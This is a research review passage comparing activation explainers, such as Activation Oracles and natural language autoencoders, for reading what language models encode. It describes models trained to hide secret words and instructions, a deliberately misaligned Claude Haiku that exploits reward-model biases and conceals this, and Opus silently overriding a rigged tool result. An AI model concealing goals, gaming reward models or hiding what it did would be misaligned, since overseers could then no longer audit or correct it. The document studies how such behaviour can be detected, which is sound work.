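A copy of Llama rebuilt the text almost word for word when given one vector for each token, scoring 95 on BLEU, a measure of word-sequence overlap that runs from 0 to 100. T5-Base, a much smaller model from Google, was the best inverter when given only the last token's vector, but it scored just 13. It turned "is the sister of Percy Snow and Eric Snow" into "is the sister of Michael Swan and Joe Swan".

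They then gave the rebuilt text and the question to a Llama model that received no activations. When the text came from all the vectors, its answers were about as accurate as the trained explainer's. The results for a single vector were more mixed:

| Question | Untrained copy, any insertion layer | Untrained copy, one insertion layer | Answer from text rebuilt by T5-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
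| Food's country of origin | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Athlete's position | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Product's company | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Star's constellation | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The rebuilt text does better than the untrained copy on currencies, foods and products, and much worse on athletes and stars. However, the untrained copy gets 32 attempts at each question, one per insertion layer. With a single insertion layer, it does worse than the rebuilt text on everything except constellations, where both nearly always fail.

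The experiment shows that an explainer could succeed by recovering the text and answering from it, but not that explainers actually work this way, since a separate model did the inverting.

The rebuilt text may also contain more information than the original words. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues consider this unlikely, because they trained the inverters to reproduce the input exactly. But the single-vector inverters often got names wrong, and their mistakes may reflect what the target had stored about those names. For the phrase "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005", T5-Base wrote "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Both are football grounds, one in Texas and one in London, but the name Pizza Hut Park doesn't reveal its sport, so the vector may have included something that Llama knew about the place. T5-Base could also have guessed a stadium from the rest of the sentence,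 and one example isn't enough to tell. A correct answer from rebuilt text may therefore not come from the input alone.

### Facts about invented people

A cleaner test needs facts that the target has learned and the explainer hasn't. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues created PersonaQA, a dataset of such facts about fictional people. Each person has a home country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They fine-tuned the target, Llama-3.1-8B, on biographies and interviews of these people, then asked explainers that had not been trained on these texts to name the attributes from the target's activations.

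In the basic version of PersonaQA, each person's attributes are ones the name would suggest. PersonaQA-Shuffled redistributes the attributes among the people, so the name no longer helps to predict them. In a later reconstruction of the dataset, for example, Ahmed Hassan is an Egyptian whose favourite food is koshari, but after shuffling he might come from Italy and prefer jollof rice. In PersonaQA-Fantasy, the attributes are invented as well as the people. The table gives averages over the six attributes.

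| Version | Text only | Untrained copy (Patchscopes) | Trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaQA | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| PersonaQA-Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| PersonaQA-Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The trained explainer apparently read a name such as "Ahmed Hassan" and supplied the country, Egypt, itself. On the basic version, it named the right country 72% of the time for people it had never encountered, which is consistent with reading the target's knowledge. But when the attributes were shuffled, its accuracy on countries fell to 3%, although the target had learned the shuffled facts in the same way. Explainers given the shuffled target's activations answered with the original attributes more often than with the ones this target had been taught.

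The untrained copy's 0.12 on the shuffled version comes mostly from sports and board games. There are few well-known ones, so 32 attempts will often include the right one by luck.

The zeros on PersonaQA-Fantasy are weaker evidence than they appear. An explainer that decoded the concept correctly would still score zero unless it wrote an invented word it had never seen. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues confirmed that the target could state these facts, but it may not retrieve them every time it processes the person's name. If it doesn't, the facts stay in its weights and no explainer could find them in the activations. The shuffled version is a fairer test because its answers are ordinary words.

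### Teaching the explainer the same facts

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues next removed the difference in knowledge between the target and the explainer by training both on a larger version of PersonaQA-Fantasy, with 200 people and at most ten possible values for each attribute. The explainer could then name some of the attributes.

They also did the reverse. The explainer had learned the facts, but the target was a Llama model that had never seen them. Its activations could contain the person's name and nothing else about the person. A faithful explainer should then score 0, but the scores for the different attributes ranged from 0.12 to 0.50. The averages are:

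| Method | Target has learned the facts | Target has not learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes, with an explainer taught the facts | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Trained explainer, also taught the facts | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Linear probe | 0.25 | – |

An explainer that can't say "the target doesn't know" will sometimes guess right, so requiring a score of 0 is too strict. With at most ten possible values, always naming the most common one would be right at least a tenth of the time. The trained explainer's 0.12 for countries could be guesswork, and the Patchscopes scores are even harder to interpret because of the 32 attempts. The trained explainer's 0.45 for favourite foods is harder to attribute to guessing, unless one food was very common.

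The comparison between the two columns doesn't depend on the guessing rate. The explainers did slightly better when the target knew nothing, so the target's knowledge made no measurable contribution to their answers. The linear probe has no stored facts. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues fitted it on 160 people and tested it on the other 40, so anything it achieved beyond guessing must have come from the activations. Its score of 0.25 suggests that the activations held little information it could use.

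A similar problem arises with real facts. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) applied Activation Oracles to Qwen3 models, which refuse to discuss some topics that are politically sensitive in China or give false answers about them. On three prompts, about Tiananmen Square, Falun Gong and the detention of Uyghurs, the oracle correctly reported that the target was hiding something. But an ordinary copy of Qwen did about as well from a transcript of the conversation, and on two of the prompts it gave more detail. The oracle also revealed the censored facts more readily without activations than with them. Its training had apparently weakened the censorship, so it was reporting what it knew itself. Three prompts are too few to measure how often this happens, but such reports could mislead an auditor trying to learn what a model is concealing.

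### How shared knowledge can look like a self-advantage

A simple formula separates reading an answer from remembering it. Leaving out lucky guesses, an explainer's accuracy is

accuracy = a + (1 − a) · r · k

where a is the share of questions for which it reads the answer itself. Among the remaining questions, r is the share for which it recovers the subject, such as the person's name, and k is the chance that its own stored facts then supply the expected answer.

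With ordinary facts, all three numbers can be high, and the accuracy alone doesn't show which of them matters. PersonaQA-Shuffled and PersonaQA-Fantasy make k close to 0, so the accuracy is roughly a. The test with an untaught target makes a equal to 0, so the accuracy is r · k.

A self-explainer can outscore an unrelated explainer on r, k or a. It may recover names more easily because the activations are familiar, which raises r. It also stores the same facts as the target, which raises k. This advantage grows if the test scores it against the target's own answers, because it shares the target's mistakes too. Only a higher a would mean that it reports more of what the target knows. Shared knowledge could explain at least part of several earlier results, including the copies' leads in Li, Guo and colleagues' patching and hint experiments. Pepper and colleagues' frozen Llama, which named unstated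 intermediate steps such as Plato, could have recognised *The Republic* and recalled its author from its own knowledge. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, shared knowledge would produce the copy's remaining lead over Qwen3-4B on factual questions, but so would better recovery of names.

The explainer's own knowledge is much less likely to confound descriptions of SAE features, because a feature direction doesn't come from a single passage that the explainer could reconstruct, and knowing the same facts about Plato or Egypt as the target helps little in describing it. Shared facts don't help much with full activations either, although an explainer can do fairly well on those by recovering the current word. The copy's 6-point lead over Qwen3-8B on held-out features is therefore better evidence of a difference in the ability to read vectors than its larger leads on questions about facts or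 answers.

Ministral's failure on Llama's activations is an intermediate case. The copy of Llama was clearly better at extracting information from the vectors, but that information could be just the words of the passage.

### What Activation Oracles recover

*Activation Oracles* offers the strongest reply to these results. It trains copies of the target on a wider range of questions about activations than earlier explainers were trained on, and reports that these copies can recover facts that appear neither in the input nor in their own training. One of its tests uses a new version of PersonaQA-Shuffled, created because the original data wasn't public. The new version contains 500 biographies and interviews for each of 100 people.

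The target learns these texts and then reads only "My name is Ahmed Hassan". The oracle receives the resulting activations and a question such as "What is this person's favorite food?". It was trained on activations from the original model, so it never learned about Ahmed Hassan. Guessing from stereotypes about his name would give the wrong answer.

For three open-weight models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training. The oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. In the formula, k should be close to 0 here, so these scores are the best evidence so far that an explainer can report what a target knows.

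They depend on the rate of lucky guesses, though. The untrained copy's 5% is a poor estimate of that rate, because it often fails to give the right kind of answer. A trained oracle that answered "football" for everyone would be right about every football fan. A better baseline would be the same oracle's score when it reads the original model's activations for the same list of names, since the original model was not trained on facts about these people. The difference between the two scores would be the contribution of the target's knowledge.

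The 35% for Haiku is also hard to interpret. All the training mixtures gave Haiku about the same score, so the broader training can't account for it. Haiku's oracle differed from the others in several ways; for example, training changed all its weights. *Activation Oracles* suggests that either this or the way Haiku absorbed the facts might explain the difference.

A low score may reflect information missing from the activations rather than a poor oracle. The fine-tuned targets answered open questions about these people with over 80% accuracy, but scored only about 55%, close to chance, on yes/no questions such as "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?" Their recall seems to depend on being asked in the form in which they learned the facts. A target given only "My name is Maria Silva" may not retrieve her favourite sport, since the prompt doesn't ask for it. No one has measured how much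 of this information the activations contain. A linear probe couldn't be trained on this dataset, because often only three to five people share an attribute.

On the yes/no questions, the oracles for Llama and Qwen outscored the fine-tuned targets. The activations may therefore hold facts that the target fails to use when the question takes an unfamiliar form. These facts aren't privileged information in the sense defined earlier, because anyone can get them by asking the target an open question, which works far better than using the oracle. The experiment suggests that an oracle can report some of a target's knowledge, but not that it reveals anything that couldn't be learned by asking the target.

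The test also doesn't check for a self-advantage, because each oracle and its target started from the same model, as in Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues' own PersonaQA experiments. A comparison could add an explainer from another model family, with equal training and a good map from the target's activations to its own. Neither explainer would have learned Ahmed Hassan's tastes, so if the oracle built from the target's base model still did better, shared facts about him couldn't explain the advantage. PersonaQA would suit this comparison well because it removes the knowledge that normally favours a copy of the target.

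Building the oracle from the fine-tuned target, which has learned the facts, would bring back the confound and can also make the oracle worse. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) used targets trained to hint at a hidden word without saying it. Oracles built from such a target very rarely recovered that target's own word. An oracle that inherits the target's knowledge presumably also inherits its training to withhold that knowledge, and a concept can be present in an activation without the oracle being able to put it into words.

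### The same words with different histories

Even an oracle that relies on the activations may recover only nearby words from them. About 600,000 of the roughly one million training examples for Activation Oracles ask for the words before or after a given position. Jakkli and colleagues therefore expected the oracles to be good at text inversion, or recovering the input text from activations, and designed tests in which this ability wouldn't help.

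In one test, the target, Qwen3-32B, received either a complete problem or one with a necessary fact missing. For example, one version gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gave only its area. The test used 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred in the target's answers in both conditions. The tokens at the point of measurement were therefore identical, but the activations came from different contexts. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It never identified the missing fact, and it reported missing information for 59% of the complete problems.

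In another test, Jakkli and colleagues studied why a reasoning model changes its mind. After oracles had correctly explained why the target wrote "Wait", the researchers edited the earlier reasoning to give the target a different reason to stop. In one problem, the target was using an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and they changed this to a check of the last digit. The oracle's answer changed to match, but the phrase "units digit" came immediately before the tokens it was reading. In the 15 edited cases, every correct update repeated a keyword from just before those tokens.

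The oracles do sometimes detect information that isn't in the text. Jakkli and colleagues steered the target towards talking like a pirate by adding a vector to its activations. At a low strength, the output barely changed, and a language model that read it found no difference, but the oracle detected a change. An explainer can't infer this from the wording or its own knowledge, so the information must have come from the activations. However, detecting an artificial vector is easier than explaining the target's ordinary reasoning.

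Some of the failures may also come from how these oracles were trained and scored. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" whatever the question. This bias reduced the original oracle's accuracy to 50%, which is chance, on a test of whether the target was telling a user what he wanted to hear. The oracle's relative confidence in "Yes" and "No" still separated the two kinds of case well, with an AUC of 0.83 (the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a negative one, so 0.5 is guessing). The bias doesn't fully explain the earlier result, since Jakkli and colleagues also used AUC on a similar task and got 0.60. But their figure is imprecise because they had only 20 prompts.

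Bauer and colleagues also changed the training questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target's reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from its activations. Their benchmark includes a test that feeds the oracle identical tokens from different contexts and checks whether its answers differ. The new oracles did considerably better on this test than the original ones, so the insensitivity to context in the swimming-pool test isn't an inherent limit of the method.

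It is still unclear whether oracles beat a good text-only baseline. Bauer and colleagues tested the original oracle on why a model is about to backtrack. Its mean score out of 5 was 1.26 when it was given only the last activation and 2.10 when it was given the last 50. The higher score beat that of an untrained Qwen3-8B given the full text, but the oracle, unlike the baseline, had been trained to answer questions of this general kind.

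In a stricter comparison, Bauer and colleagues trained a copy of the target on the same questions, with the preceding text in place of the activations. It did about as well as the oracle. They describe this only in a footnote and don't consider it strong evidence, because they ran it once, early in the project. It deserves a proper replication, because a copy that reads the same text may be able to use its own activations instead of the target's, as it may have done in the patching experiment. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of Jakkli and colleagues' study, recommends that every future evaluation include a weaker check, running the oracle without activations.

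Bauer and colleagues argue that if the text-trained copy matched the oracle on every task, oracles would have no advantage for monitoring a model whose text is available. Oracles could still show whether an activation contains a piece of information, and they could help audit a model that differs from the explainer. The Ahmed Hassan case is an example of the second use, since a copy of the original model can't infer from his name that he likes jollof rice.

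## Trained copies of the target against other interpretability tools

Someone auditing a model usually has to choose between an explainer and older methods, such as the logit lens, SAE features or questioning the target, rather than between two explainers. Since late 2025, researchers have compared these methods several times, nearly always with an explainer that started as a copy of the target or of a sibling model. The explainers recovered hidden words and instructions more often than the logit lens did, and in one audit they helped where SAEs didn't. On one test, though, prompting the target worked better than any tool that read its activations.

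These results are useful for choosing a tool, but they are poor evidence of a self-advantage. An explainer can write sentences, answer questions and draw on general knowledge, none of which an SAE can do. An unrelated language model with the same training could also do these things, so a copy of the target may beat an SAE just because it is a language model.

### From LatentQA to Activation Oracles

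Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA in 2024 as the task of answering open questions about activations in plain language. In their data, the target reads an instruction that should shape its behaviour. Barez and colleagues give the example of an instruction to evoke "a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in the next reply. The explainer receives the target's activations, but not the instruction, and must answer questions such as how the assistant will phrase its responses. A commercial language model wrote the instructions, questions and answers. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues used LatentQA's training method, latent interpretation tuning, to compare Llama with Ministral.

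*Activation Oracles* keeps the question-and-answer format and adds two other kinds of training data, for about a million examples in total.

| Training data | Examples | What the oracle has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the target's instructions (LatentQA) | 64,000 | A free answer, for example to "What is the assistant's tone?" |
| Classification | 336,000 | Yes or no, for example to "Is this statement true?" |
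| Predicting nearby text | 600,000 | The words before or after the activations |

The prediction task needs no labels, so any text can supply more examples. Most classification questions come with a single activation, because an oracle given the activations of a whole passage could often reconstruct the text and classify that instead.

To insert an activation, the researchers put a placeholder in the oracle's prompt and change the oracle's own vector at that position after its second layer:

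h′ᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

Here hᵢ is the oracle's vector at placeholder i, vᵢ is the target's activation, and ‖·‖ is a vector's length. If hᵢ has length 50 and vᵢ has length 200, the formula shrinks vᵢ to length 50 before adding it. This norm matching removes the need to search for a good scale, which was a major difficulty with untrained copies. It also discards the activation's original length, so the oracle cannot use that information.

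Pan and colleagues replaced the placeholder's vector instead of adding to it. *Activation Oracles* reports that with replacement after the second layer, the vectors at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training, and that addition avoided this. Injecting after the second layer instead of the first raised Llama-3.3-70B's scores by 1% to 11% on three tests, although training loss for the smaller models was about the same either way.

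### Finding what a model was trained to hide

The main tests used models that Cywiński and colleagues had fine-tuned in 2025 to keep secrets. In the Taboo test, each of twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B gives hints about a different word, such as "moon" or "gold", but never says it. Other versions of Gemma act on an assumption about the user's gender but deny making it. A version of Llama-3.3-70B follows an extra instruction written in base64, an encoding most people can't read, without revealing it.

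The researchers prompted each target to reveal its secret, collected its activations on that prompt, and asked the oracle one direct question about those activations. The table compares the oracle with the best white-box method (one that uses the target's internals) and the best black-box method (one that uses only the target's inputs and outputs).

| Secret | Oracle | Best white-box rival | Oracle against the best black-box method |
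|---|---|---|---|
| Word (Taboo) | 21% | Logit lens, 4% | Equal or better |
| User's gender | 97% | SAE, lower | Equal or better |
| Encoded instruction | 59% | Logit lens, 52% | Worse |

The best black-box method had the target continue a user's message that began with words such as "The secret is". With the encoded instruction, this extracted the secret more reliably than the oracle did. If prompting can recover an instruction, it isn't privileged information, however well an oracle can read it from the activations.

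The researchers trained the oracles only on the original models' activations, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. In these tests, the oracle and its target are therefore separately trained copies of the same original model. That makes the Taboo result more convincing, since an oracle that never learned the secret word can't recall it, though it could still guess. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a check for guessing in a similar test, which counted how often descriptions of one model mentioned another model's word. Such mentions were rare except for generic words. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the original model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models that were hiding something else, so a correct "book" is much weaker evidence than a correct "moon".

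The size of the Taboo lead also depends on which activations the oracle reads. The 21% is for the whole prompt, and the oracle did noticeably better when it read only the token that opens the assistant's reply. For an explainer trained on the LatentQA data alone, the same change raised accuracy from 4.4% to 21.6%, a gain as large as the oracle's whole lead over the logit lens. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't test which token works best, and *Activation Oracles* recommends the full prompt as the simplest default.

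The other tools' scores come from Cywiński and colleagues' own experiments, where the methods took up to four hand-tuned steps. The oracle needed less work. The researchers testing it wrote two questions for each test and kept the one that did better on validation prompts. For the encoded instruction, they also had GPT-4.1 shorten the oracle's answer to the phrase the scoring expected. The comparison fairly shows that the oracle is more convenient, but it is a less exact test of accuracy.

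None of these tools can substitute for an explainer model unrelated to the target. The logit lens even decodes activations with the target's own unembedding matrix, so the comparison on Taboo is between two ways of using nearly the same weights.

### Describing what fine-tuning changed

Another test used six fine-tuned models, three based on Qwen3-8B and three on Gemma-2-9B. Each was trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports, with ordinary chats making up half of the data. The researchers ran each model and its original on a harmless request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They gave the differences to the oracle and asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An agent built on GPT-5, which could also question both models, read ten of the oracle's answers and then guessed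 the topic of the fine-tuning.

The comparison method was Minder and colleagues' Activation Difference Lens, which applies Patchscopes to the same activation differences and also adds them to the model's activations to see how its generated text changes. Tuning the strength of that addition takes about 100 trial runs per task. Both methods averaged 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly higher than an agent that could only talk to the models.

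A score of 2 means that the agent identified the topic, such as finance, but did not recognize that the advice was harmful. Higher scores may have been impossible, because only one of the six models misbehaved noticeably on unrelated questions. The tie therefore shows that the oracle needed less tuning, but not which method would find more in a model with more to find. Patchscopes uses an untrained copy of the target, so this test also partly compares a trained copy with an untrained one.

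### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

LatentQA and Activation Oracles both need questions with known answers, and researchers rarely know what an activation encodes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the known answers with a test of reconstruction. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA), developed at Anthropic, has two parts, both of which start as copies of the target. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a description z of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If R(z) is the rebuilt activation, training minimises

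loss = average over h and z of ‖ h − R(z) ‖²

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average over h of ‖ h − h̄ ‖²)

An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 is perfect. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of the error from guessing the average.

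Starting both parts as plain copies doesn't work. The verbalizer has never met an activation from deep in the network in the place of a word, and it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore train in two stages:

1. In the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage and describes what a language model would probably be attending to at its last token. The verbalizer learns to write this description from the target's activation at that token, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the description. FVE reaches about 0.3 to 0.4.
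2. In reinforcement learning, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and gets a higher reward for those that the reconstructor can turn back into something closer to the original. The reconstructor keeps learning from the same descriptions. FVE reaches 0.6 to 0.8.

The warm start also keeps the descriptions readable. Nothing in the loss requires English, and in some early runs without a warm start the text became garbled while FVE kept rising. The researchers also penalize drifting too far from the starting model's writing style. To check whether the descriptions carried information in a private code, they shuffled the points in finished descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

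But the method relies on more supervision than its title suggests. Opus never sees the activation, so its descriptions are guesses about what a model might be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The style of these guesses persists after the later training.

Judging by the method, using a copy of the target should help the reconstructor more than the verbalizer. The reconstructor is a copy cut off at the layer that h came from, so it already produces vectors in the same space as h, which an unrelated model would have to learn from scratch. The verbalizer's head start looks smaller because it initially produces nonsense. In informal trials, even a copy did slightly better when a learned affine map transformed the activation before insertion, and an unrelated verbalizer could use the same kind of map.

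Editing a description can change what the target does. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the next line with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse" throughout the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the target's activations. The steering worked only about half the time, making the new line end in "mouse" or "house". This supports the description of the plan, since editing a rhyme the target wasn't using should have had no such effect. However, the edited description contained the word "mouse", which might have promoted that word directly.

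A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked Opus for an odd number but revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus usually gave an even one. An edit to the description changed "reward" to "penalty" without mentioning any number. Adding the resulting difference made odd answers much more common, and had a larger effect than adding a random vector.

### How far to trust the descriptions

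NLA descriptions often contain false details. When the target read a passage about Korean historical records, one description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a set of royal annals that wasn't in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from many descriptions and compare them with the target's input. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the text.

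Claims that reappeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use as a test of single claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same through reinforcement learning, so a rising FVE doesn't mean a description has become more factual.

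Based on these results, the researchers advise reading descriptions for themes, giving more weight to details that recur across tokens, checking claims about the input against the input itself, and confirming any important conclusion with another method. In one case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code execution tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before it called the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how SAE features affect an output, and found features for numbers ending in 91 active on the original question.

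This advice rests on claims about the input, which anyone can verify. The main reason to use an NLA is to get claims about the target's beliefs, and these claims can't be checked directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied one such claim, that the target suspects it is being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and flagged the response if any token's description mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Opus never said it suspected a test. They also flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

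A verbalizer copied from the target could produce some of this result on its own. Some flagged descriptions named a benchmark, such as SWE-bench, a set of coding problems. The verbalizer might recover the problem's format from the activation and recognise the benchmark itself, whether or not the target had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider such extra inference less likely from a single activation than from a full transcript, but they accept that a verbalizer could add conclusions the activation doesn't contain. They also found that adding a vector for "this is a test" to the target's activations made the flags more frequent, and subtracting it made them rarer. This shows that the descriptions respond to what is in the activations, but how often they overstate the target's suspicion is still unknown.

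The paper's other measurements track NLAs during training. On five tests with known answers, such as inferring a user's occupation, scores rose along with FVE, although on one test the score rose only from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that a language model with the full input would score highly on all five, so these tests can't show that an NLA is better than reading the text.

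### An audit with and without NLAs

The most direct comparison with SAEs is an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned. Anthropic first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the root cause, which was that the model had learned that these behaviours were documented biases. The researchers varied which tools the agent could use and how much of the training data it could search.

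| Training data the agent could search | Adding an NLA | Adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent could find the root cause | No reliable help |
| All stages | It found the root cause more often | No reliable help |
| Only the stage with the invented documents | No benefit, because a search finds them quickly | No reliable help |

The SAE had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of exploiting a reward model. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, an agent succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the invented documents. Here, both tools were trained only on generic text, which was meant to make the comparison fair.

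The NLA and the SAE weren't quite equal, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the NLA from the misaligned model, so its weights already contained information about the Oxford study that the SAE lacked. The NLA's descriptions sometimes named the study even when the target was answering a general question, and the researchers interpret this as training that brought out information already in the model. The verbalizer might have decoded the study from the activation, or it might have detected signs of an odd recipe there and supplied the study from its own weights.

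Two controls could separate these possibilities. An NLA built from the original Haiku 3.5 would contain no information about the study, so any mention of it would have to come from the activations. The existing NLA could instead read the original model's activations, in which case any mention of the study would come from the NLA alone. Both controls seem feasible, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs work well on other fine-tuned versions of a model, though they haven't studied this carefully.

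An auditor would still count recall as a success. The verbalizer is a copy of the target, so a fact stored in its weights is evidence of what the target's weights contain, and an unrelated explainer could not have supplied it. Starting from the target may therefore be better for auditing even if it doesn't make interpretations of activations more accurate. It isn't guaranteed to help, though. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, the oracles built from secretive models very rarely recovered those models' own secrets.

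The scoring may also have favoured the NLA. The researchers found that an earlier grading scheme gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so they added a rule to credit reports in which such evidence labelled a behaviour as a reward-model bias. An NLA can write that label in a sentence, which a feature for chocolate in recipes can't do. The change seems reasonable given what the audit was meant to find, but it rewards the form of evidence NLAs produce.

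The advantage was also narrow, since agents with an NLA didn't uncover significantly more of the individual biases. The advantage depended on the layer too. NLAs trained at a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

### Restricting the explainer, or changing its training

An NLA's reader can't tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence. Predictive Concept Decoders, which Huang and colleagues introduced in December 2025, address this by passing the activation through a sparse bottleneck, which reduces it to a short list of active concepts, and basing the answer on that list. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the purpose as grounding answers in the mechanism. The design combines the limited vocabulary of an SAE with a language model's ability to answer questions. A reader can see which concepts an answer rests on,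 but the explainer's own knowledge remains a problem, because it could still answer "Egypt" from a concept that only encodes an Egyptian name.

Bauer and colleagues kept most of the design of Activation Oracles but changed how they are trained. They made four changes to an oracle for Qwen3-8B and measured the effects on AObench, their own set of tests, which adjusts scores so that chance is 0. The original recipe scored 0.244.

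- New questions about the target's reasoning, in place of the LatentQA questions, raised the score to 0.310. This was the largest single improvement.
- Predicting text that the target had written itself, instead of text from the web, raised it to 0.274 when the researchers made no other change.
- Activations from about 62% of the way through the model worked better than those from the middle, and five neighbouring layers together worked better still.
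- Doubling the strength of the inserted activation had little effect on the overall score, but improved the result on a test for invented details from 79% to 85%.

With all four changes the oracle scored 0.435, but Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and put more weight on the answers being less vague and easier to use. They also show how to filter out bad answers by sampling ten answers per case and keeping only the cases where at least eight agree. On a secret-word test, an oracle that read one token was right 46.6% of the time without filtering and 94.3% of the time on the cases that were kept, but the filter discarded about four fifths of the cases.

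Bauer and colleagues gave the same oracles extra training on a set of narrow tasks about a model's reasoning, but the oracles consistently failed to beat linear probes, the simplest rival tool. Bauer and colleagues recommend oracles for complex, open-ended questions, such as why a model backtracked, but note that reading the target's written reasoning often gives the same insight. Similarly, no activation-reading tool improved on the transcript in Karvonen and colleagues' test with edited prompts.

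Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared two ways to prepare a copy of Opus 4.6 for answering questions. One copy first went through NLA training. The other first learned to reproduce the words that came before an activation, a task much like the largest part of the Activation Oracles data. Both then trained on the LatentQA questions and did better than a copy trained only on those questions. The simpler preparation often worked as well as NLA training and took less compute. Rewording a question could shift a score by 10% in either direction, so small differences in score between such explainers mean little.

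Each of these experiments changed the training but kept the same starting model, and Bauer and colleagues' score still rose by more than three quarters. A researcher who compared a copy of the target with an unrelated explainer trained differently could easily mistake an effect of the training for a self-advantage.

### Where the case for starting from the target comes from

Barez and colleagues state that starting an explainer from the target usually works better than starting from another model, and take this as a sign that the target already encodes much of what it needs to interpret itself. They cite no source for this comparison. Their previous sentence cites the LatentQA, Activation Oracles, *Building Better Activation Oracles* and Predictive Concept Decoders papers, but only for the claim that researchers typically start from a copy of the target.

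Training a decoder from a copy of the target does not test the alternatives. *Activation Oracles* trained each of its four oracles from the model whose activations that oracle read, and it cites two other works on explaining a different model. Costarelli and colleagues (2024) showed that an explainer can interpret other models' activations, and Li, Guo and colleagues compared self-explainers with Qwen3-8B and other models. None of Bauer and colleagues' four changes concerned the starting model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started both halves of their NLAs from the target.

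The direct evidence therefore comes from the few studies that varied the starting model. Qwen3-8B scored lower on Llama's features, and Ministral failed on Llama's activations. Both results support the survey's statement for cases where an unrelated explainer has to learn an unfamiliar activation space from labelled examples alone.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer*, which gave every explainer a trained adapter, provides only weak evidence that a model interprets its own architecture's activations better than an external decoder does. The shared Qwen3-4B explainer and the self-explainers performed largely comparably. Two of the self-explainers, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, also have two and three times as many parameters as the shared explainer, so greater general skill could account for part of their remaining lead.

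Researchers would also have good practical reasons to train a copy of the target even if an unrelated explainer were equally accurate. *Activation Oracles* trained its oracles with LoRA, so one set of weights in memory could compute the target's activations with the adapter off and explain them with it on. An unrelated explainer would need a second model in memory and usually a map from the target's activations to its own. Training the oracle for Qwen3-8B took about ten hours on one H100 GPU.

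## Whether a model predicts its own answers better than another model does

In other studies, researchers ask a model how it would answer a question, or why it gave an answer, and check whether a second model can predict the first as well as the first predicts itself. These studies don't extract activations from either model.

These results are only indirect evidence about how well a model interprets activations. A model predicting its own answer can use the internal states it computes while reading the question, but it doesn't have to interpret a vector inserted into its prompt. If it succeeds, that suggests it can use some of its own states to describe itself. A failure wouldn't show that a copy of the model is bad at explaining its activations, because training on activations may teach a skill that answering ordinary questions doesn't require.

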